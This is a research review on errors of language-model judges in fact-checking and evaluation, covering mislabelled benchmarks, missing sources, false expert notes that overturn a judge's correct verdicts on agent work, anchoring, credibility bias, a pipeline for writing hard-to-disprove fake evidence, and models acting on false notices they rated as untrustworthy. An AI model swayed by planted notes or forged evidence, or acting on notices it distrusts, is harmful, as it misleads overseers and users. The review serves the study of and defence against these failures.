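Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such errors in 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They had already removed statements that nobody could check on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". Four language models then judged the remaining items. Where a model disagreed with the human label, three model-based checks examined its reasoning, and only items that passed all three went to people. Two annotators reviewed each of these 344 items:

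| Finding | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The true number of faulty labels could be higher, because nobody reviewed items on which all four models agreed with the label. The review was difficult. The two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of items, and each item took about four minutes. They also read the model's reasoning before deciding, which may have persuaded them to accept some of its mistakes.

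After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth among nine systems, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The four models that had flagged the items were not ranked, but other general-purpose models may share their standards, so the cleaning could have favoured prompted judges. Even so, the changes in rank cast doubt on small differences between judges, such as MiniCheck's lead of about one point in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. That lead was measured on LLM-AggreFact, which supplied 11 of the 14 benchmarks that Seo and colleagues used.

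Errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected estimate. Prediction-powered inference estimates the share of items that the human annotators would label "sufficient", whether or not they are right. If they overlook the decisive sentence in 10% of sufficient items, the estimate will be 54% when the true share is 60%, and collecting more judge labels will not reveal the error.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem for abstention. If 6.7% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will appear to make mistakes on 6.7% of items. A developer could not show that the judge's error rate is below 5% unless the judge abstained on many of the mislabelled items.

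Rechecking only the items on which the judge and annotators disagree will find some mistakes, but it misses mistakes they share and tends to move the labels towards the judge's answers. A random sample of the items on which they agree needs checking too. More checking may not produce a single correct label for ambiguous items, such as those in *AmbiFC*. Abstaining on them may help, since Jung and colleagues found that people agreed with each other less often on the items their system abstained on (82%) than on those it judged (90%).

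## Errors that come from what the judge is shown and told

A judge may make mistakes because the model is too weak for the task, or because the prompt lacks the passage that settles the question or contains a remark that points to the wrong verdict. The error rate does not distinguish between these causes. A stronger model should help if the model is too weak, but if the problem is in the prompt, it might make the same mistakes and cost more to run.

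### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on seeing the source. They had the same model judge each item twice with the same instructions, once with the source document and once without it.

One of their examples is an answer about the cost of a second floor. The correct verdict depends on whether the source passage gives a price range per square foot or does not mention cost. Without the passage, the judge receives the same input in both cases, so however capable it is, it will tend to give the same verdict in both and be wrong in one.

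The test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact and three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, not far above chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Without the document, Opus scored only 0.012 higher than Gemini, though it costs 10 to 17 times as much per token.

A second test used answers from RAGTruth and measured how closely the text that each judge flagged overlapped with the errors that people had marked:

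| Judge | F₁ without the source | F₁ with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

A better model helped here mainly when it had the source. Opus led Gemini by 0.140 with the source and by 0.024 without it.

The clearest benefit of showing the judge the source is fewer false alarms. On LLM-AggreFact, Gemini rejected 43% of supported claims without the source and 15% with it. There is weaker evidence that the source helps a judge find more errors. On a larger RAGTruth sample, Gemini was counted as finding 65% of the marked errors without the source and 91% with it under a lenient scoring rule. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, the figures were 95% without the source and 92% with it. The 95% is so high because, without the source, Gemini quoted so much of each answer that its quotations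 covered most of the errors anyway.

Seeing the source did not help on every task. On summaries of long documents, Gemini's balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700. In translations from English into German and Russian, it found fewer errors when shown the English text.

### References, wrong sources and extracts

Many evaluation systems give the judge a reference, an approved answer or summary for the same input. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a reference can replace the source, using news summaries in which people had labelled each sentence as correct or wrong. Precision here is the share of flagged sentences that contain an error.

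| What Gemini saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| The article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| A reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| The article and a reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

Showing the judge the article alone raised precision by 0.195. Adding a correct reference summary cut that gain to 0.035, a reduction of 82%.

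The likely reason is that an article can have many good summaries. Suppose an article says the water plant supplies 14,000 homes and the reference summary leaves this out. A sentence giving the number is correct, but a judge that compares it with the reference will find no support for it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Gemini relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding a passage in an article, but they did not test this explanation.

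References are more useful when a question has only one correct answer. On such questions, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with background knowledge and 0.645 with neither. Even then, the reference has to be complete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), annotators found 26 correct answers that were wrong according to the references. These answers received average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 from judges given only the references and 0.65 to 0.78 from judges given retrieved facts.

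Better instructions may reduce these errors. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that references were more helpful to judges choosing between two answers when the prompt explained how to use the references. Those judges were assessing overall quality, so the result does not show that better instructions would have prevented the false alarms on news summaries.

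A source from the wrong item did more harm than an incomplete one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the source of a RAGTruth answer with one belonging to another answer, Gemini's false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the true source, there were 7.5. Gemini also found more of the marked errors with the wrong source than with none, apparently because it flagged more text overall. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the true source lowered recall by only two to five percentage points.

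The judge needs only the relevant part of a source. In the experiments on small checks, showing it the most relevant 11% of sentences preserved 98% of recall. Removing those sentences and keeping the other 89% nearly tripled the false alarms. A search that returns most of a document can therefore still omit the evidence the judge needs.

### Acting on an uninformed judge's reports

A wrong report does more damage when another system acts on it. For instance, a fact-checking system might delete the correct statement that the water plant reopened, because its judge was not shown the official notice.

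Kumar and colleagues measured this kind of harm with IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses. Gemini listed the defects in each response, the original model revised it, and the program checked the requirements again.

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
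| Gemini, shown only the response | 70% |
| Gemini, shown the instruction too | 88% |
| The checking program's list of failures | 90% |

The original responses met 84% of the requirements, and revising them using the uninformed judge's reports made them much worse. The models fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the responses had already met. Gemini had wrongly reported 185 of these as failures. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while changing something else. In a smaller test with three rounds of revision, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

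This set-up is harsher than most real ones, because the judge saw neither the user's request nor the requirements. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran another test in which Gemini saw the request without its requirements, as if those were in a separate set of instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points, to about 14 points below the share met when the models were simply told to revise.

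Some of the harm comes from revision itself. On arithmetic problems, an instruction to revise with no other feedback reduced the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while the uninformed judge's reports reduced it only to 85%. On factual questions, the judge's reports did about as much harm as the instruction alone.

Seeing the right material is not always enough. Gemini's reports still slightly lowered the arithmetic score when it had the problem statements. Claude Haiku 4.5's reports made the results worse on all three tasks without this material, but improved them by 6 to 16 points with it.

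Kumar and colleagues wrote down specific predictions before most of these runs. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their targets and 50 went in the expected direction. The predictions that informed judges would outperform uninformed ones mostly held, but those about single items, which were based on information theory, failed. The record is in a private repository without an independent timestamp, so outsiders can't confirm when the predictions were made.

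### A false note from an expert

One remedy for errors caused by missing evidence is to let the judge collect evidence itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the judge's verdicts secure. Their judges graded AI agents that had rearranged files, changed databases, searched the web, worked in a command-line terminal or fixed software bugs. Each judge could read the agent's full record and use tools to check the result.

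Brown and colleagues recorded the judge's verdict, then repeated the test with a note added to the judge's instructions. The note stated, without giving evidence, that a senior expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

The harmful flip rate measures the damage:

harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that become wrong with the note / all verdicts that were correct without it

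If a judge is right on 80 of 100 tasks and the note makes 20 of those verdicts wrong, the rate is 20/80, or 25%. The 20 tasks that the judge got wrong before seeing the note count only toward the helpful flip rate, the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrects.

| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Harmful flip rate, average of five datasets | Accuracy with notes against correct verdicts only | Accuracy with notes against every verdict |
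|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 40% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 38% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 27% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 17% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

Averaged over the datasets, a single false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. For individual judges and datasets, the share ranged from 3% for Sonnet on bug fixes to 77% (36 of 47) for Qwen on databases. Opus was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate when the notes opposed only its correct verdicts. Sonnet had also produced the bug fixes, so its stability on them may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

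The effect depends on the note's wording and its supposed source. A hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the confident note. In a related test, Sonnet marked which types of error were present in failed attempts. Telling Sonnet in a note that the errors were present had about three times the effect of asking it to check for them. Notes attributed to an expert also had about twice the effect of notes attributed to another language model.

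Less explicit cues can sway judges that have no tools. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included an attempt number and a low score, supposedly from an earlier evaluation but in fact random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average, by up to 0.7 points. In a separate classification task, when the prompt contained a wrong earlier label, GPT-4.1 adopted it for 17 of the 167 messages it had previously labelled correctly. A system that passes one judge's verdict to the next may therefore spread the first judge's mistakes.

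### How the note changed the verdict

Brown and colleagues compared each judge's work with and without the note and sorted the harmful flips into three kinds:

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invented a fact or a requirement to justify the verdict in the note.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge searched less thoroughly and stopped when it found something that agreed with the note.

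One judge placed too much trust in an expert's note. An agent had to add 200 customer records to a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and that the fields it checked were correct. It still failed the agent, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." This judge gave the note as its reason, but judges do not always disclose what influenced their verdicts.

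In one case, the judge hallucinated a requirement. The task required three distinct, non-empty text-editing macros, and the agent supplied them, but the judge lowered the agent's score because two were not "meaningful".

The judge passed bad work because it investigated too little. An agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but analysed 12 invented ones instead. The judge made 30 tool calls, found the mistake and gave a completeness score of 25 out of 100. When it was given a note saying that the work was complete, it stopped after 11 calls and gave a score of 95.

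Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of the harmful flips by the two Claude judges. In most of their harmful flips, these judges had already found the right answer, so more searching would not have helped. The other two judges' harmful flips were spread more evenly across the three kinds of failure.

Three language models assigned these categories, and one, Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges being studied. As a check, three people classified 97 harmful flips without seeing the models' labels. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models matched the human majority in 74% of cases and reported hallucination too often. The human labels support the finding that over-trust is the main problem, but not the exact shares for each judge.

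### What a warning costs

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet:

| Remedy | Harmful flips, before and after | Helpful flips, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| Advice distilled from the judge's past runs | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
| A checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
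| A second review of "fail" verdicts for specific evidence | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

The warning was the most effective remedy, but it also prevented many corrections. Some of those corrections were luck, because Sonnet had followed a note that happened to be right. Across all four judges, about a third of the helpful changes in verdict came from better investigation. In one case, a judge could not open a web page and assumed that the agent's claim about it was true. When given a note that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy and discovered that the claim was false.

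Whether the warning helps depends on how often the notes are right. Suppose Sonnet judges 1,000 tasks, gets 750 right, and then receives a note contradicting each verdict. Without the warning, it abandons 135 correct verdicts and fixes 75 wrong ones, a net loss of 60. With the warning, it abandons about 38 and fixes 30, a net loss of about 8.

In this example, the notes are wrong three times out of four. A real reviewer should do better. If *q* is the share of contradicting notes that are right, the warning prevents harm in 13% of the cases where the note is wrong and prevents a correction in 18% of the cases where it is right. The two effects balance when

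13(1 − *q*) = 18*q*

which gives *q* ≈ 0.42. If more than about 42% of contradicting notes are right, the warning lowers accuracy, assuming that the flip rates stay the same. The calculation probably flatters the warning, because Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would receive.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also got mixed results from a warning. When they told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier evaluations, the wrong labels no longer reduced its overall accuracy in the classification task. They tested the warning with numerical scores on only one text, and it did not reduce the shift. So removing an irrelevant earlier score from the prompt is safer than asking the judge to ignore it.

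### Separating missing evidence from misleading cues

Kumar and colleagues and Brown and colleagues found different faults. When the decisive evidence was missing, changing the model made almost no difference on LLM-AggreFact. When the evidence was available but a note contradicted it, average harmful flip rates ranged from 17% to 40% depending on the model. A developer should therefore supply the source before paying for a better judge, then test how that judge handles misleading remarks.

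This does not settle how much the model is to blame. An expert's opinion is normally evidence, so a judge has some reason to follow it when its own findings are unclear. It has much less reason to do so when it has already counted all 200 records. Neither experiment varied both the evidence and the note, so neither shows whether the judge would defer less if the evidence were clearer.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, came closer to such a test. They asked judges whether answers cited technical standards that newer documents had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the cited standard and the newer document. In some conditions, they also saw a line from a record of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted the relevant entry. The table shows how many of the same 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

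| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", labelled as unverified | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The judges had the same documents throughout, so missing evidence cannot explain the drop. Nor did the drop require a false statement, since "no replacement recorded" was literally true. The warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 8 of 48 current documents as replaced when it had only the texts, none when the record listed them as in force, and 8 again when the warning accompanied the record. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges switched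 from trusting the record to trusting the texts rather than weighing one against the other.

A fuller experiment would independently vary whether the decisive passage is present, what note the prompt contains (true, false or none), and which model acts as judge. Changing these factors together could hide opposing effects. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) independently varied the facts of past cases and their recorded outcomes, and found that they pushed new decisions in opposite directions.

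The claims should also concern facts that the models could not have learned in training, such as the reopening of an invented water plant. Otherwise, a judge's prior knowledge could affect its verdicts, as in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which examines judges that fail to follow a reference because it conflicts with what they learned in training. If a false note changed verdicts only when the official notice was missing, the remedy would be better retrieval. If it changed them just as often with the notice in the prompt, developers would instead have to change how the model weighs a document against someone's opinion of it.

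## Errors that come from the judge's beliefs and from how evidence is written

A judge can reach the wrong verdict even when it has the right evidence and its prompt contains no misleading note. Language models learn many things in training, including which news outlets people trust, so a model may lean towards an answer before it reads any evidence. A model's "belief" here means the answer it gives when the prompt contains no evidence.

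The way evidence is written may also affect a judge's verdict. A forged notice in the style of a water company might persuade a judge more easily than a neighbour's true but badly spelled message. Researchers disagree about how much judges weigh the content of evidence and how much they rely on whether it matches what they learned in training and sounds trustworthy.

### Ratings of news sources

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the text of 2,286 English-language news outlet homepages. Each model had to label each outlet "reliable" or "unreliable", with no definition of either word.

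They compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100. According to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, NewsGuard applies nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owners, and considers a site reliable if it scores at least 60.

The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable outlets, with GPT-4o mini rejecting 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Results were similar when the models were compared with a second rating organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check. They were often more than 90% accurate on outlets with high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labelled about three-quarters of the medium-credibility outlets "unreliable".

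A homepage rarely shows whether an outlet corrects its errors, so the models lacked some of the evidence that NewsGuard uses. They may have relied on the outlet's reputation instead. When Loru and colleagues gave the models only the web address instead of the homepage, Gemini's F₁ score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. The address alone was enough for most of the agreement with NewsGuard. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the homepage when they had it, because an outlet's name and homepage usually point to the same label. Putting one outlet's name on another's homepage would help show which of the two the models rely on.

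The evidence that wording drives the ratings is weaker. Each model listed keywords to explain its label, and words from the homepage that it considered critical. These included "local news" and "evidence-based" for reliable outlets, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. Keywords that only summarised the pages were much the same for both groups, so Loru and colleagues infer that the outlets cover similar topics but present them differently. But the models wrote the keywords along with the labels, so the keywords may be justifications for the labels rather than causes of them. A direct test would be to rewrite the pages without changing their facts and see whether the ratings change.

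Loru and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 non-experts on 27 Italian outlets. Gemini and the people each chose and ranked five criteria, then read each outlet's homepage and up to two articles. Gemini rejected every outlet that NewsGuard rated unreliable, but it also rejected many that NewsGuard rated reliable. The people's labels had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini usually ranked openness about ownership among its top three criteria. Judging by their rankings, the people relied more than Gemini did on surface features such as tone and professional writing.

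Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, found weaker agreement with experts. For a 2025 version of the paper, they gave nine models only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for credibility ratings from 0 to 1. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, Spearman's correlation averaged 0.79 between models but 0.50 between models and experts. The two studies are compatible because separating clearly good outlets from clearly bad ones is easier than ranking thousands of outlets.

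Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree with each other because they learned from the same descriptions of well-known outlets. Relying on names can also lead models to confuse one organization with another. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

To isolate the effect of a source, researchers at the University of Zurich kept the text identical and changed only its stated author. This changed models' ratings and revealed a strong bias against texts attributed to Chinese authors, as UZH News reports in *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*. Some response to the source is reasonable, though. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models faced with conflicting facts favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media. A judge with those preferences would trust an official notice about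 the water plant over an anonymous post, but it would also give extra weight to a forged official notice.

### Political asymmetry

Both studies of news outlets found that models favoured left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues repeatedly sampled 40 outlets for each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard label. Among the reliable outlets, the models mislabelled right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

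Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating for 2,683 sites. By this measure, seven of the nine models significantly favoured left-leaning sites. All nine favoured right-leaning sites when a single line in the prompt told them to identify as Republicans. When the line told them to identify as independents instead, five showed no significant bias, and the ratings moved closer to the experts'.

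Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training data, so a model may confuse ordinary conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same words. They do not conclude that the models are partisan. Reliable right-leaning outlets may also tend to score closer to NewsGuard's cut-off of 60, which would make them harder to classify. Subtracting the expert ratings partly addresses that problem, but any bias in those ratings would still affect the result.

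### When agreement with experts is enough

Loru and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text replaces verification. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, arguing that a language model can tell reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy with earlier patterns in language. The news experiments do not establish this. Gemini's score rose when it had the homepage, so it evidently used some of the content.

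A rating can still be useful regardless of how the model produced it. Yang and Menczer suggest that models could give researchers an affordable reference for source credibility. For example, someone studying how misinformation spreads needs totals across many known outlets, and can check a sample of the model's ratings against expert ratings and correct the totals for the errors. If the study compares left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, it needs a separate correction for each group.

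Agreement with experts is less reassuring when reputation is a poor guide to reliability, such as when an outlet is new, a trusted outlet publishes a false story, or someone imitates a trusted source's style.

### Manufactured evidence

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested how models respond to false evidence that is designed to be hard to disprove. They used GPT-4.1 to turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims, ranging from blatant falsehoods to subtle distortions. GPT-4.1 then produced supporting evidence for each claim in three roles:

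1. A planner drafts several pieces of evidence.
2. A reviewer looks for conflicts with widely known facts.
3. A refiner rewrites the evidence to remove those conflicts but keep the misleading message, and the reviewer checks it again.

The models being tested rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are the average ratings for the subtly distorted claims:

| Model | No evidence | First draft | One round of rewriting | Three rounds |
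|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

The first drafts had little effect, and GPT-5 became more sceptical after reading them. Three rounds of rewriting raised belief by an average of 93%, or about 1.6 points, across all the models and kinds of claim. The percentage is large partly because the ratings started near the bottom of the scale. For blatant falsehoods, GPT-5's rating rose from 1.19 to 2.86, still below the midpoint.

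The evidence also changed the models' advice. Wan and colleagues sent 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, with and without the evidence. GPT-5's advice changed in 29% of cases, often from cautious to riskier. Reasoning did not make Qwen-turbo less susceptible to the evidence. Its belief ratings were 23% higher with reasoning on than off.

These results do not show whether style or content persuaded the models, because the rewriting both polished the prose and removed contradictions. The models also may not have made a mistake. A judge with no reason to doubt the evidence should raise its rating, and human experts also found this evidence credible, rating it 3.79 out of 5 on average. The main experiments include no true claims with equally polished evidence, so they cannot show how well the models separate honest from fabricated evidence.

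The proposed remedy adds another model, the analyst, which describes the apparent intention behind each piece of evidence, and puts this description before the evidence as a warning. With GPT-4.1 as the analyst, belief ratings fell by an average of 32%. GPT-5's rating for the subtle claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, still above the 1.94 it gave without any evidence. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it had also written the evidence. With Qwen2.5-72B as the analyst, the average reduction was only 11%.

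To show that a model can detect the intention, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the fabricated evidence, and it correctly labelled about 99% of the pieces as supporting their claims. Honest evidence for a true claim would also support it, so this does not test whether a model can detect deception. The warning might simply make models discount any supporting evidence, including the genuine notice that the water plant had reopened.

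### Acting on evidence the model distrusts

A model's low credibility rating is useful only if it affects what the model does next. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using 196 false notices and a genuine counterpart for each. The notices asked the reader to do things such as enter login details, make a payment or change a schedule. A model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to carry out the notice's request with simulated tools.

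| Model | Harmful actions, no rating requested | Harmful actions, rating first | Harmful actions on notices it rated 1 to 3 | Harmful actions, rating first and a warning | Genuine requests completed, without and with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96%, 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99%, 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100%, 100% |
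| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99%, 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89%, 48% |

Asking the models to rate a notice's credibility reduced harmful actions by an average of 15 percentage points, but they still often acted on notices they had rated low. Gemini refused every false request for login details or payment, yet it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, locations and procedures, which it had given an average rating of only 1.7.

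Much of this behaviour seems to come from following the user's instructions. When users forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, but completion of genuine requests fell by a similar proportion. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the credibility rating by about one point but reduced harmful actions by only five percentage points.

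The warning was more effective, but it also nearly halved the number of genuine requests that Gemini completed. As with the warnings against false notes from experts, a drop in one kind of error is not enough to show that the model judges better.

Kanaan and colleagues also trained two of the models on 249 genuine notices and 249 false ones, with refusal as the correct response to the false ones. On 204 real attacks, the rate of harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 87% to 16% for Gemma 2 9B. After training, Gemma completed 84% of genuine requests, down from 98%. The training protected the models less when they weren't first asked for a credibility rating, with harmful action rates of 71% for Llama and 44% for Gemma.

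A fact-checking system faces a similar risk if the same model rates the evidence and then writes the verdict. The model might call an anonymous post unreliable and still rely on it. A developer can avoid this by having ordinary code remove low-rated evidence before the model writes the verdict, much as EASE discards evidence that its judge labels insufficient. If the ratings are wrong, the code may still keep unreliable evidence or remove reliable evidence.

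### Evidence that contradicts what the model learned

The experiments on manufactured evidence suggest that models give up their beliefs too easily, but other studies, such as *Judging Against the Reference*, found that judges keep their beliefs even when the reference they are given contradicts them. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-4o judged whether an answer matched a reference. Its average kappa with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators, and in some of the disagreements GPT-4o had followed its own knowledge rather than the reference.

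Kochelka and colleagues found that language models were only slightly less faithful to false data than to true data when writing sentences from it. They collected facts about Czech and Slovak topics, made false versions by swapping names, places and dates, and had nine open models turn both versions into sentences. The difference in faithfulness was 0.05 points on a five-point scale when Kimi K3 scored the sentences, and 0.18 when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview did. Kochelka and colleagues trust Kimi's figure more because Kimi's scores agreed better with people's.

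Even the smaller figure may come from the judge rather than the writers. On 648 sentences that people had also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than the human scores by 0.35 points for true data and 0.16 points for false data. The 0.19-point gap between these differences is about four times the effect measured using Kimi's scores.

Disbelief does not clearly explain Kimi's bias. When asked to classify the sentences, Kimi labelled 44% of those based on true data as contrary to fact. It was also no harsher than people on the sentences it labelled contrary to fact. Telling DeepSeek whether the data were true, false or invented raised its scores and lowered its agreement with people.

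The strength of the model's belief may explain why these studies disagree. Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts that models were less likely to know, so the data often contradicted only a weak belief, if any. The effect of belief was clearer with a famous date. When the data placed the Battle of White Mountain in 2013, Llama 4 Scout changed the year to 1620, the correct year, despite instructions to use only the data.

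The results on manufactured evidence fit the same explanation. The first drafts, which could obviously conflict with known facts, persuaded hardly any of the models. The rewritten evidence avoided those conflicts and was much more persuasive. Judges may resist evidence that contradicts something they learned well but accept plausible evidence on anything else. This is a conjecture, because the studies used different models, tasks and scores.

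### Telling a model that a measurement is unreliable

Sometimes the evidence includes a measurement that another program estimated. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Derived Measurements Mislead*, examined whether a language model treats such estimates as facts. They gave Qwen3-8B a heart-rhythm label calculated from an optical sensor like those in wearable devices. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity and is more accurate, provided the reference but was not given to Qwen.

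In one test, the sensor label was "regular" although the ECG showed an irregular rhythm. Qwen accepted the label in all 300 cases. It had no information suggesting an error, so this shows only that it accepts a sensor label by default. In the other test, the label was correctly "regular", but the prompt mentioned a history of severe rhythm problems. Qwen wrongly rejected the label in all 297 cases that it had judged correctly when the history was neutral.

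Guo and colleagues then added a note that rated the label's reliability as "high" or "low" and gave a score. A separate model wrote the note from the sensor signal. To test whether Qwen used the note's content, they repeated the experiment with other patients' notes.

| Qwen's original error | Corrected with the patient's own note | Corrected with another patient's note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
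| Accepted a wrong label | 44.8% | 18.7% | 26.2 points |
| Rejected a correct label | 96.2% | 73.7% | 22.5 points |

Whether Qwen used the information in the notes is best measured by how much more often the patient's own note corrected an error than another patient's note did. This difference is similar for both errors. The notes corrected the second error far more often overall, but most of those corrections didn't depend on the particular patient, since another patient's note corrected 74% of the errors. This is probably because most sensor readings were reliable, so a randomly chosen note would usually have the right rating.

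The notes left 55% of the wrongly accepted labels uncorrected. Some correct notes may have had no effect on Qwen's judgment, but the model that wrote the notes also got some of them wrong. The notes did little harm elsewhere. Qwen requested unnecessary checks on 3.6% of the reliable measurements it had previously accepted.

### A test of whether a judge weighs evidence

The same method could test a judge of written evidence. A judge that weighs evidence should change its verdict when the relevant facts change, but not when only the style does. The claim about the invented water plant would suit this test too.

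| Change to the official notice | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Replace "reopened on Monday" with "is still closed" | The verdict changes from true to false |
| Keep the facts but rewrite the notice in clumsy prose | The verdict stays the same |
| Keep the text but attribute it to an anonymous post | The evidence stays sufficient but becomes less reliable |
| Substitute a notice about a different plant | The verdict becomes undecided |

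The test needs many claims, half of them true, with equally well-written evidence for both halves, so that a judge can't do well by distrusting everything. Repeating it with famous facts, and with evidence that contradicts them, would show how much the judge's beliefs interfere with its judgments. For the third change, UZH News suggests that developers ask the same question about real material with and without the source's name.

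Suppose that reversing the facts changes 90 of 100 verdicts and rewriting the prose changes 10. Some of those 10 changes may be random, since 9% of Kimi's scores changed when Kochelka and colleagues gave it the same prompt twice. Running the unaltered prompts again would measure this random variation. If about 9 verdicts changed on the second run, 10 changes from rewriting the prose would indicate almost no sensitivity to style, whereas 40 would clearly indicate that style was affecting the verdicts.

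## Where training labels come from and which errors they pass on

A model trained on another model's labels may copy the first model's mistakes, or average them out and judge more accurately than the first model. The outcome depends less on how many mistakes the first model makes than on whether those mistakes follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a teacher model labels 1,000 items, each a claim with its evidence, and gets 70 wrong, which is roughly how often ChatGPT disagreed with people in the check of EASE's labels. In 70 of the 1,000 items, the evidence is a notice that refutes the claim, such as the notice that the water plant is still closed. The correct label for these items is "sufficient".

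If the errors fall at random, the teacher mislabels about 5 of the refuting notices and gets the other 65 right. It mislabels a similar share of every other kind of item. A student that learns the most common label for each kind will therefore learn the right one, and it can become more accurate than its teacher.

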